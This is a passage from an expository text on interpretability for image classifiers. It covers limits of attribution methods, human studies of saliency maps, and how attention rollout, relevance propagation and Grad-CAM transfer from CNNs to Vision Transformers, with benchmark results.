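The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the inputs vary continuously around the image, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about. A black baseline usually meets this condition. Second, the set of possible networks includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

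One input is enough to show why the result holds. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two functions:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x beyond it

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every method that satisfies completeness gives the input a value of 1 in both cases. But raising the input slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g. The attribution can't distinguish them because it depends only on the total change from the baseline, which is the same for both even though g rises above 1 before falling back to it.

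The plain gradient distinguishes them, since it is 1 for f and −1 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to an input if the changes are small enough. The theorem doesn't apply to linear networks, because their slope is the same everywhere. It doesn't apply to Grad-CAM either, because Grad-CAM is not complete, but that is no evidence that Grad-CAM can be used to answer such questions correctly.

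Trained networks might still be easier to interpret than the theorem's worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline. They then trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, were all close to random guessing. However, they tested single pixels, and people usually read heatmaps by region.

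*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving values to groups of features instead of individual ones. For example, if a network outputs 1 for "dog" only when the image contains both an ear and a muzzle, removing either one lowers the output to 0. This suggests a value of 1 for each, but the two values would add up to 2. A single value of 1 for the pair describes the network correctly.

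Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network many times to answer it. To find out whether a network uses a watermark on X-rays, a researcher can alter the watermark on many images and measure how much the output changes. This is similar to occlusion, except that the researcher chooses the region and the change to test a specific suspicion.

### Approval and performance

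Even a faithful heatmap helps only if people make better decisions with it. Many studies instead ask people whether they like or trust the heatmaps, and the answers can be misleading. In Bhusal and colleagues' study, students found the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks with blurring more trustworthy than those of ordinary networks, although the ordinary networks were more accurate on unaltered images. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants were most confident about the Vision Transformer features whose responses they predicted worst.

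Experts' opinions have the same limitation. Krebs and colleagues showed one experienced pathologist CAM and HiResCAM maps, but not the occlusion maps. He found that both marked the known patterns of cancer, that CAM also marked the patterns of healthy tissue, and that HiResCAM produced many more false positives. His comments are useful for choosing a method, but they don't show whether a heatmap would make his diagnoses more accurate. Poolpol and colleagues cite a study by Wollek and colleagues in which radiologists considered attention-based heatmaps useful, which is also a judgement about the heatmaps rather than diagnoses.

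The original Grad-CAM study that asked workers to name the object being explained measured how well they could read the picture, not how well they could judge whether the network was right.

When a doctor decides whether to accept a network's answer, average accuracy can hide an important loss. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 scans. Without heatmaps, a doctor accepts 80 of the 90 correct answers and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, judging 80 + 6 = 86 answers correctly. With heatmaps, the doctor trusts the network more and accepts 88 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. The total rises to 88 + 2 = 90, but the doctor now catches only 2 of the network's 10 mistakes instead of 6. To detect this, researchers have to report results separately for the network's correct and incorrect answers, because a question about satisfaction would not reveal it.

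Heatmaps may give no warning of a mistake. Ahmed and Syfullah examined five images that their sign-language network had misclassified. In each one, the heatmaps for the wrong sign and the correct sign both lay on the hand, and differed only in how much of it they covered. Across all 40 errors, the network gave the wrong sign an average probability of 0.81. Someone who accepted any answer with a high probability and a heatmap on the hand would have accepted many of these mistakes.

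### Finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not in general, such as a hospital's watermark on its X-rays. Heatmaps are most useful when the shortcut has a clear location and someone can recognise it as wrong. The shortcut used by the classifier that mixed up doctors and nurses met both conditions, because the heatmaps marked faces and hair.

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut, such as a watermark, can check whether the heatmap is bright there and then test the suspicion by removing the watermark from the image. An unknown shortcut is harder to find, because the reader has to notice something wrong without knowing what to look for. For example, if one hospital's scanner produces slightly brighter images, the cue is spread over every pixel, and the heatmap may still be brightest over the lungs, where a doctor expects it to be.

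A shortcut can also lie on the object itself. In Ahmed and Syfullah's examples, the heatmaps stayed on the hand even in front of coloured lockers and a whiteboard covered in writing, which is good evidence that the network didn't rely on the background. But the same people appeared in the training and test images. When Ahmed and Syfullah trained the network on 30 people and tested it on 6 others, accuracy fell from 96.37% to 85.18%. The original accuracy probably came partly from familiarity with those people's hands. A heatmap on the hand can't reveal this, because it doesn't show whether the network recognised the sign or the person making it.

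## Why did work on Vision Transformers begin from the CNN methods?

Like the classifiers described so far, a Vision Transformer (ViT) takes a photograph and outputs one score per class, but it relates pieces of the image to one another instead of sliding filters over it layer after layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the transformer, a design for processing text, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They changed as little as possible, using square patches of the image in place of words.

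### From patches to class scores

A photograph of 224×224 pixels, cut into patches of 16×16, has 14 patches along each side, or 196 in all. Each patch contains 16×16×3 = 768 numbers. The same matrix of learned weights turns each patch's numbers into a vector called a token. A token has 768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original versions, and 1,024 in ViT-Large.

The token alone doesn't indicate where the patch was in the photograph, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid. It also includes a class token, which begins as the same learned vector for every photograph and brings the total to 197 tokens. After the last layer, the classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone.

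Self-attention moves information between tokens. Each token yields three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

where d is the length of a query and softmax applies to each row separately. The weight Aᵢⱼ is the share of token j's value in the output for token i. If a query gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three keys, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the output is the three values mixed in those proportions.

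With 197 tokens, A has 197×197 = 38,809 weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which perform this calculation in parallel with different queries, keys and values. ViT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one photograph produces 144 such matrices. After attention, a small fully connected network processes each token separately. Both steps have shortcuts like those in ResNet, which add the step's input to its output.

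A filter in an early CNN layer covers only a few neighbouring pixels. In a ViT, any patch can affect any other from the first layer, and the network has to learn from the training images which patches are neighbours. It can classify images surprisingly well without this information. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position embeddings, so that the network received the patches as an unordered set, accuracy in a test with five labelled photographs per class fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%.

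### Old methods and tests for a new network

Several CNN methods worked on Vision Transformers without changes because they don't depend on convolution. A gradient saliency map needs only a class score that can be differentiated with respect to the pixels, and occlusion needs only an image and the resulting probability. Grad-CAM had to be adapted because it needs feature maps.

Researchers could also compare new methods using existing tests and published scores, nearly all of them from CNNs. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that most evidence on how well heatmaps work still comes from CNNs. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) proposed a new heatmap method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, two months after the original ViT paper. They wrote that the definition of an explanation was controversial and that they aimed to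 do better on the field's accepted benchmarks.

Researchers also wanted to know whether the two kinds of network process images differently. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs alone, ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. After pretraining on 303 million photographs, the largest ViT reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a very large ResNet pretrained on the same collection. With enough data, a ViT may learn what is built into a convolution. To find out, researchers had to look inside ViTs for familiar features of CNNs, such as local receptive fields. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, likewise expected a direct comparison to be informative because so much was already known about CNNs.

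### The inspection figures in the original paper

Dosovitskiy and colleagues inspected their network with four kinds of figure, and most have a recognisable CNN ancestor:

| Figure | Closest CNN counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-embedding filters | Pictures of first-layer filters | Simple patterns that could describe fine detail within a patch |
| Similarity of position embeddings | None, because a CNN has the grid built in | Nearby patches have similar embeddings |
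| Attention distance | Receptive field size | A mixture of short and long distances in early layers, mostly long ones later |
| Attention maps | Heatmaps | Bright areas on the object in the example photographs |

The match with CNNs is closest for the filters. Multiplying every patch by the same matrix is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the width of its filters, so the weights apply to colours and can be displayed as images. The network in this figure had patches of 32×32 pixels and 1,024 filters. The figure shows the filters' main principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. Each component mixes all the filters, so a smooth component doesn't mean that any single filter is smooth. This makes the figure less useful for finding faulty filters than a plot of AlexNet's first layer.

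The figure shows the cosine similarity between the position embedding for one place in the grid and those for all the others. Nearby patches had the most similar embeddings, and patches in the same row or column also had similar ones. The network had therefore learned the two-dimensional layout that is built into a CNN, although the exact pattern varied with the training settings.

Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention. If a head gives half its weight to the patch itself, 30% to a patch 16 pixels away and 20% to one 160 pixels away, the distance is 0 + 4.8 + 32 = 36.8 pixels. In the lowest layers, some heads drew on most of the image while others drew mainly on nearby patches. This short-range attention was less pronounced in hybrid networks, where a ResNet processed the image first, which suggests that the short-range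 heads work similarly to early convolutions.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues call this distance analogous to receptive field size, but the analogy is loose because a receptive field includes effects passed on by earlier layers, whereas attention distance describes the weights of one head in one layer. An average of 36.8 pixels could equally come from a head that attends only to patches about that far away.

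### Does a ViT represent images as a ResNet does?

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they made a table of how similar its vectors were for every pair of images, and then measured how well two such tables matched:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

K and L are the tables for the two layers after centring, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. CKA is high when both layers represent two dogs similarly and a boat differently, even if the layers have different numbers of units.

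Representations differed clearly between a ResNet's early and late layers but were much more alike throughout a ViT. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, so the ViT reached a similar representation in fewer layers. The final third of the ViT's layers was less similar to any part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly process the class token.

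CKA can't show whether the two networks use the same features. Rotating all the vectors in a layer doesn't change the CKA value, but when Bau and colleagues did this to AlexNet, it destroyed most of the recognisable units. Raghu and colleagues caution that CKA reduces a comparison to one number, and they added other tests.

One of these tests concerned locality. They grouped the attention heads in a ViT's first layer from most local to most global and compared each group's output with early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew, so the global heads computed different features from the early ResNet layers. When they trained ViT-Large and ViT-Huge on ImageNet alone, the early layers did not learn to attend locally, and accuracy was much lower. This fits the idea that large ViTs need a great deal of data to learn the locality that convolution builds in, although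 the smaller training set could have lowered accuracy in other ways too.

Raghu and colleagues also applied a CNN method directly. To measure effective receptive fields, they computed the gradient of a layer's central position with respect to the pixels, which is in effect a saliency map for an internal unit. The fields grew gradually through the layers of the ResNet, while those in the ViT started larger and covered the whole image about halfway through the network. The central patch still had a strong influence in the ViT because the shortcuts carry each token's earlier contents forward.

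A heatmap laid over the 14×14 grid assumes that a late token still represents its own patch. In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, even in the final block, and this localisation was stronger than in ResNet. It was weaker when they trained a ViT to classify from the average of all tokens, as ResNet does with its feature maps, instead of from a class token.

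Ghiasi and colleagues agree about every layer except the last. They took the classifier trained on ViT-Base's class token and applied it, unchanged, to individual patch tokens after the final layer:

| What the classifier received | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| The class token, as usual | 84.20% |
| One patch token, averaged over all positions | 75.75% |
| One patch token, at the best position | 80.16% |
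| A class token kept apart from the patches until the last layer | 78.61% |

Almost any patch token could therefore replace the class token, and they conclude that the last layer spreads the same information across all of them, much like average pooling. Raghu and colleagues had found that single patch tokens classify poorly in a ViT with a class token, but they used different trained networks and fitted a new classifier to ten photographs per class, so neither result directly tests the other. A token could also be similar to its own patch and still contain information about the whole image. A layer before the last is a safer choice for heatmaps, because both groups found that tokens keep their location there.

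Ghiasi and colleagues synthesised images for the units of ViTs and saw the same progression with depth as in CNNs, from edges and textures to whole objects.

### Attention rollout

Attention weights can't simply be read as an explanation of a Vision Transformer's output. The class token's row in the last layer gives one weight per patch, but by then each token contains information from many patches. A high weight on the token at a dog's ear patch could therefore reflect information from the grass.

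Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They designed it for language models, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for their attention maps. The method has three steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer to get W.
2. Allow for the shortcut, which carries each token forward unchanged, by computing A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix.
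3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, with later layers on the left: R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁.

Here is the calculation for two tokens and two layers:

```
            attention W      A = 0.5W + 0.5I

layer 1     0.6  0.4         0.8  0.2
            0.2  0.8         0.1  0.9

layer 2     0.2  0.8         0.6  0.4
            0.4  0.6         0.2  0.8

rollout A₂ · A₁              0.52  0.48
                             0.24  0.76
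```

The first row describes the first token. In layer 2, 80% of the first token's attention goes to the second token, but rollout attributes only 48% of the first token's final contents to the second token's input. This share is the sum of two paths. The information can move to the first token in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or it can move in layer 2, which contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. To make a heatmap, one takes the class token's row of R, leaves out its own entry and arranges the other 196 numbers in a 14×14 grid.

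Rollout gives the same map for every class because its formula contains no class score. The attention weights are fixed once the photograph has passed through the network, and choosing "cat" instead of "dog" changes only which output of the final classifier one reads. Rollout also leaves out the values v, so a patch can be bright even if the vector it passed on was almost zero, and a patch that lowered the class score looks the same as one that raised it.

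Although rollout applies only to transformers, Abnar and Zuidema first tested it by comparing it with occlusion and gradients, on models that process text. They trained a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For occlusion, they replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. For a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the methods with gradients, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

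Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* notes more generally that an attention map is not automatically an explanation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not as an exact account of how the tokens change.

### Relevance propagation through attention

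Chefer and colleagues wanted a map that depends on the class and takes the rest of the network into account. They started from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a unit's share of the class score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.

Two parts of a transformer cause problems for this rule. The first is the usual nonlinearity, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that also produces negative numbers. Chefer and colleagues therefore count only the positive contributions in layers with learned weights. The second is the shortcut, which adds two vectors that may nearly cancel. If their contributions are 100 and −99, the sum is 1, and the plain rule assigns relevances of 100 and −99. They instead rescale each part by its absolute size, which gives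 100/199 = 0.503 and 99/199 = 0.497. These still add up to 1, and neither can exceed that total.

They then combine the relevance R of each attention weight with the gradient ∇A of the class score with respect to that weight:

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A × R)⁺

The multiplication is entry by entry, and the plus sign means that negative products become zero. As in rollout, the method multiplies the matrices of all layers and takes the class token's row.

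Suppose that the class token gives a weight of 0.5 to a patch with a cat and 0.5 to a patch with a dog. For the cat score, the gradients might be 2 and −1 and the relevances 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.6 and −0.2, and the method removes negative values, so only the cat's patch stays bright. For the dog score, the gradients would have the opposite signs and only the dog's patch would remain. Rollout would mark both patches equally for either score. The method mostly combines earlier techniques. The backward shares come from LRP, the product with a gradient and the removal of negative values resemble Grad-CAM, and the chain of matrices comes from rollout.

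They tested it with ViT-Base on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and measured the area under the network's accuracy curve. They also measured the IoU between the maps and hand-drawn object outlines in 4,276 photographs.

| Method | Highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) | Mean IoU with the outlines |
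|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP, last layer | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Relevance and gradients combined | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The new method was best in every column, but it led rollout by only 3 points in one masking test and 1 point in the other. Most of its advantage came from combining relevance with gradients. Using only the last layer, without the chain of matrices, it still scored 18.01, 52.43 and 59.93.

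Grad-CAM's poor result may be due more to how it was adapted than to the idea behind it. The classifier uses only the class token, so the final patch tokens have a gradient of zero, and ordinary Grad-CAM on them would be blank. Chefer and colleagues instead used the class token of the last attention layer as the feature map. This was the best way they found, but other adaptations are possible. Even this version gave different maps for two objects in the same photograph, which none of the other older methods did.

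### What "baseline" meant

In that table, Grad-CAM is a baseline to beat. Such comparisons are useful, but a method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked ten heatmap methods on seven transformers and one CNN, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.35. They could compute rollout for only one of the transformers, because the other six have no class token.

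CNN research also set the expectation that an explanation should be a heatmap for one photograph and one class, and that a good heatmap should cover the object. Chefer and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether a map should contain all of an object's pixels or only the few places that decide the label. They still tested their method against object outlines, although such a test can penalise a correct map, as in Draelos and Carin's example of the train tracks.

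Later work kept the same expectations. *ViTmiX* (Hogea, Onchis and colleagues, 2024) combined pairs of ViT heatmaps and chose among the combinations by their overlap with object masks. The best pair, LRP with rollout, reached an IoU of 48.4%, compared with 46.5% for rollout alone. This supports using the pair to outline objects, but it isn't evidence that the heatmap faithfully shows what the model relied on.

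Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, define a heatmap method as a function that takes a network, an image and a class and returns a score for every location. They apply this definition to CNNs, ViTs and Vision Mamba, a newer design, and compare the maps with records of where people looked. A faithful map can disagree with these records, because a classifier can be right by using parts of an image that people don't look at.

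These expectations also leave out most of a ViT's attention. A heatmap made from one attention matrix shows the class token's weights on the 196 patches, which are 0.5% of the matrix's 38,809 entries. Nearly all the other entries are weights between patches, such as how much the token for a dog's ear drew on the token for its muzzle. CNN visualisation methods had no way to display these pairwise weights because a standard CNN doesn't have them.

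## Which CNN methods carry over to Vision Transformers?

Occlusion, gradient saliency maps and t-SNE run on a Vision Transformer without changes, though they may work less well than on a CNN. For t-SNE, the class token can serve as the vector for each image. Activation maximization and Grad-CAM also require choosing which activations inside the network to maximise or weight. A ViT has several candidates, and the results depend heavily on the choice.

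### Activation maximization: readable and unreadable units

Ghiasi and colleagues started from noise and maximised the sum of one unit's activations over all patches, which corresponds to maximising a whole feature map in a CNN. They took 400 steps with a total variation penalty. At each step they averaged over eight copies of the image, each with a random shift of up to 32 pixels, random changes to the colour channels and added noise.

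The recipe failed on queries, keys and values, where it produced mostly high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in deep layers as in early ones. It worked on the feed-forward layer, the small fully connected network that follows attention in each block. In ViT-Base, this layer expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU and reduces the result to 768 again. The readable images came from the 3,072 numbers after GELU. Ghiasi and colleagues checked 38 networks, including several later transformer designs.

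They suggest that the network packs too many features into 768 numbers, so each number has several meanings, while 3,072 numbers leave room to separate the features. They did not directly test this explanation, which is the superposition hypothesis again. The attention formula may be another reason. Rotating all the queries and keys of one head by the same matrix leaves every product q·k unchanged, so nothing in the formula ties a feature to a single entry of a query. GELU acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately, which favours using them individually.

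Ghiasi and colleagues printed each synthetic image beside the photographs that activated the unit most and a map of the patches where it was active. One synthetic image suggested gravel, and in the matching photograph, of a lizard on a gravel road, the unit was active on the gravel and not on the lizard. Another unit came from a ViT trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with their captions. Its synthetic image showed a crowd of people, which would have been misleading alone, because the photographs also showed many copies of other objects. The unit seemed to respond to repetition.

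The pictures also led to a hypothesis that could be tested. Synthetic images from ViTs had more detailed backgrounds than those from CNNs, so Ghiasi and colleagues measured how well both kinds of network classify photographs with the object or the background masked:

| Network | Normalised top-5 accuracy, whole photograph | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
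| 50-layer ResNet | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |

ViT-B/16 is ViT-Base with patches of 16×16 pixels. The ViT made better use of the background when only the background was visible, and its performance also dropped less when the background was removed. The masks were rectangles, so some background remained around the object.

In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi used the same method to visualise ViT-B/16 and three CNNs. The images for the class scores showed the expected colours and textures in all four networks, but the ViT's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to self-attention and also suggest that larger networks give more abstract images. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations because the only transformer was also the largest network, with 86 million parameters compared with 25.6 million for the largest CNN.

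For the intermediate layers, they maximised entries of the 768-number tokens rather than the 3,072 feed-forward units. Ghiasi and colleagues had found the feed-forward units much easier to interpret than other parts of the network, so this choice, rather than the ViT, may explain some of the difficulty. Both groups judged the images by eye, and neither tested whether the images help people predict how a ViT unit responds to new photographs, a test Borowski and colleagues ran on GoogLeNet.

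### The choices hidden in "Grad-CAM on a ViT"

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient. In a ViT, the closest equivalent of a feature map is one entry of the token vector, followed across all patches. If Fₖ(i) is entry k of the token for patch i, and S is the class score, the direct translation for 196 patches is

αₖ = (1/196) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Fₖ(i), L(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖFₖ(i)).

The program leaves out the class token, which has no place in the photograph, and arranges the 196 values of L in a 14×14 grid. The formula still doesn't determine the heatmap. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, an audit from August 2026, sets out what a researcher has to decide:

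| Choice | Options in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any of the 12 blocks |
| Numbers used as F | Normalised tokens before attention; attention weights; output of each head; normalised tokens before the feed-forward layer; output of the feed-forward layer; output of the whole block |
| Gradients used for the weights α | The average over the patch tokens, or the gradient of the class token |
| Attention heads, where F has them | Add them up before or after ReLU |

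The last choice can change the map considerably. If two heads contribute 3 and −2 at a patch, adding them first gives ReLU(1) = 1, while applying ReLU to each head first gives 3 + 0 = 3.

Twelve layers, six sets of numbers and two sources of gradients already give 144 combinations. The audit reports well over 100 plausible maps for one ViT-B/16, and shows many of them for a correctly classified photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Some maps marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the maps that marked the dog. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer.

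A plausible-looking map is a poor reason to choose a layer, though. A researcher who tries several settings and publishes the map that best covers the dog has picked the explanation that matches what people expect.

### Why last-layer maps can be blank

In a plain ViT, the classifier receives only the class token. Suppose that this token has two numbers after the last block, c₁ and c₂, and that the class score is 2c₁ − c₂. Two patches have the final tokens (3, 1) and (1, 4):

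```
                          patch A     patch B
final token                (3, 1)      (1, 4)

gradient of the score      (0, 0)      (0, 0)
map from patch gradients      0           0

class-token gradient       (2, -1)     (2, -1)
weighted sum                  5          -2
map after ReLU                5           0
```

The patch tokens don't appear in the formula for the score, so their gradients and every weight α are zero. The gradients and weights are also zero for patch tokens taken after the attention step in the last block, because the feed-forward layer processes each token separately and can't pass information from a patch to the class token.

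Using weights from the class token avoids the blank map but changes what the map means. The value of 5 for patch A is the score the classifier would give if patch A's token replaced the class token. Changing patch A's final token would still not change the actual score. Such a map may also give little information about where an object is. In an example from Ghiasi and colleagues, a last-layer feature that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the whole photograph.

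Using the input of the last block instead solves the problem, because attention in that block still carries information from the patches to the class token. The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam does this by default in its ViT recipe, which takes the normalised tokens before attention.

### What 175 papers reported

The audit examined how researchers handle these choices, using papers found through Google Scholar in April 2026. It was limited to the main open collections of computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS conference and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of about 550 candidates, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT or a related network.

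| Support given for using Grad-CAM on a ViT | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or an explicit earlier adaptation to ViTs | 26 | 15% |
| Work that contains an adaptation, without stating that they used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

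The 26 papers in the second row used 13 different adaptations, so even careful authors don't share a convention. Of the 175 papers, 77% used the heatmaps only as illustrations, and another 13% built them into a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask. In such a system, an unreported choice can change the results as well as a figure.

A heatmap can be right without a stated justification, and the 58% may include many sensible maps made with a library's default settings. But a reader can't reproduce a map, or tell what it measures, from the words "we used Grad-CAM" alone. The sample is also limited to a few publishers and includes networks such as Swin, whose tokens keep a grid and leave less room for doubt.

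About a third of the papers studied models that combine images with text, where the ambiguity is greater. In some of these models, each word of a caption has its own attention weights on the image patches, and so its own map. A map for the word "dog" in a caption doesn't show the same thing as a map for the class "dog".

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In a preprint from August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 heatmap methods on eight networks under the same conditions. The networks were a 50-layer ResNet, the plain ViT-B/16 and six later transformers:

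- Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer
- PVT-v2, in which the tokens attend to a shortened list of keys and values
- MaxViT-S, which alternates attention within blocks and across a sparse grid over the whole image
- MobileViT-v2, which mixes convolution with attention
- EfficientViT in two sizes, B1 and B2, which replaces the softmax in attention with a cheaper linear formula

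Every network classified the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and each heatmap explained the class the network had predicted. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. For Grad-CAM, they used the last feature map of each network, except in ViT-B/16, where they used the normalised tokens that enter the last block. They did not search for the best layer.

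They measured location with the pointing game, using a box around each object, and with its energy-based version, using the object's exact outline. Each cell gives the pointing-game score first and the energy-based score second:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
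| Gradient saliency map | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

Grad-CAM located objects almost as well in the plain ViT as in the ResNet. The plain gradient map did much worse, and its brightest pixel was hardly more likely to fall inside the object's bounding box than a random pixel. Averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of the image helped, as it had on CNNs.

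Pointing-game scores overstate how well nearly every method locates the object in these photographs. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average and usually include the centre, so a map with a single bright spot near the middle will almost always score a hit. On the ResNet, eight of the 11 methods that could run scored at least 0.92. Grad-CAM got a perfect score on Swin-B because its peak was always inside the box, even though about half of the map's brightness lay outside the object.

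The energy-based score has its own bias, against coarse maps. Swin-B's last feature map has 7×7 entries, each covering 32×32 pixels, so a Grad-CAM map can't follow an outline closely even if it marks the right place. VarGrad, which works at the pixel level, equalled or beat Grad-CAM by this measure on five of the eight networks, but not on ViT-B/16.

### Where Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ fail

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the object's box less often than a random point did. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients could still locate the object, scoring 0.88 and 0.90 in the same pointing game. Nishankar and colleagues found that the network has a 7×7 feature map like Swin's, but its activity is spread more evenly. Over 20 photographs, the variation between positions, relative to the average, was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. The researchers attribute Grad-CAM's failure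 to linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every position.

The explanation is plausible, but the networks also differ in other ways, including size, which ranges from about 9 to 88 million parameters. Size alone is unlikely to be the cause, because EfficientViT-B2 has 24 million parameters, about as many as a 50-layer ResNet, and the smaller EfficientViT-B1 scored higher, at 0.70.

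Grad-CAM++ already failed on the plain ViT, where its pointing-game score was 0.49. Its maps were also unstable. For each of 100 photographs, Nishankar and colleagues measured the largest change in the map when they altered the photograph slightly. The median was 2.03 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.24 for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM++ value was 523 for one photograph, and for 12 others its map had the same value everywhere.

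The coefficient in Grad-CAM++, a = 1/(2 + gT), shows how this can happen. In a CNN, the feature maps have usually passed through ReLU, so their sum T can't be negative, and the denominator is at least 2 wherever the gradient g is positive. Tokens can contain negative numbers, so T can be negative in a Vision Transformer. With g = 1 and T = −1.99, the denominator is 0.01 and a is 100. If T changes slightly to −2.01, a becomes −100.

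Negative numbers can't be the only cause, because Swin's tokens have them too and Grad-CAM++ was as stable there as Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the denominator comes close to zero mainly when attention connects all tokens at once. The results fit this argument. Grad-CAM++ was stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2, but on MaxViT-S, whose grid spans the whole image, it produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 photographs. They did not test the argument directly by changing the attention in one network while keeping the rest fixed.

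The same experiment gave an example of the problem that the audit describes, because two versions of plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 produced different results. Average instability was 1.94 in the main test, but 0.27 when the researchers repeated it with their own short version of the code. They attribute the difference to the code and the exact choice of layer.

### How far the rankings agree

The methods' rankings on different networks had a mean rank correlation of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), clearly above the 0 expected from shuffled rankings. The correlation between the ResNet and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A method's success on a ResNet is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a transformer.

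Part of the disagreement may be noise. Most of the ResNet ranking depends on small differences near the top of the pointing-game scale, which a few photographs could reverse. The methods that involve randomness were also run with only one random seed. Noise doesn't explain the large falls, such as Grad-CAM++'s from 0.97 to 0.49.

The benchmark can't show which heatmaps are faithful. Nishankar and colleagues tried to measure this by altering 224 randomly chosen values at a time and checking whether the change in the output matched the heatmap. The average correlations all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Altering 224 values changes less than half a percent of a 50,176-pixel image, which may be too little to affect the output measurably.

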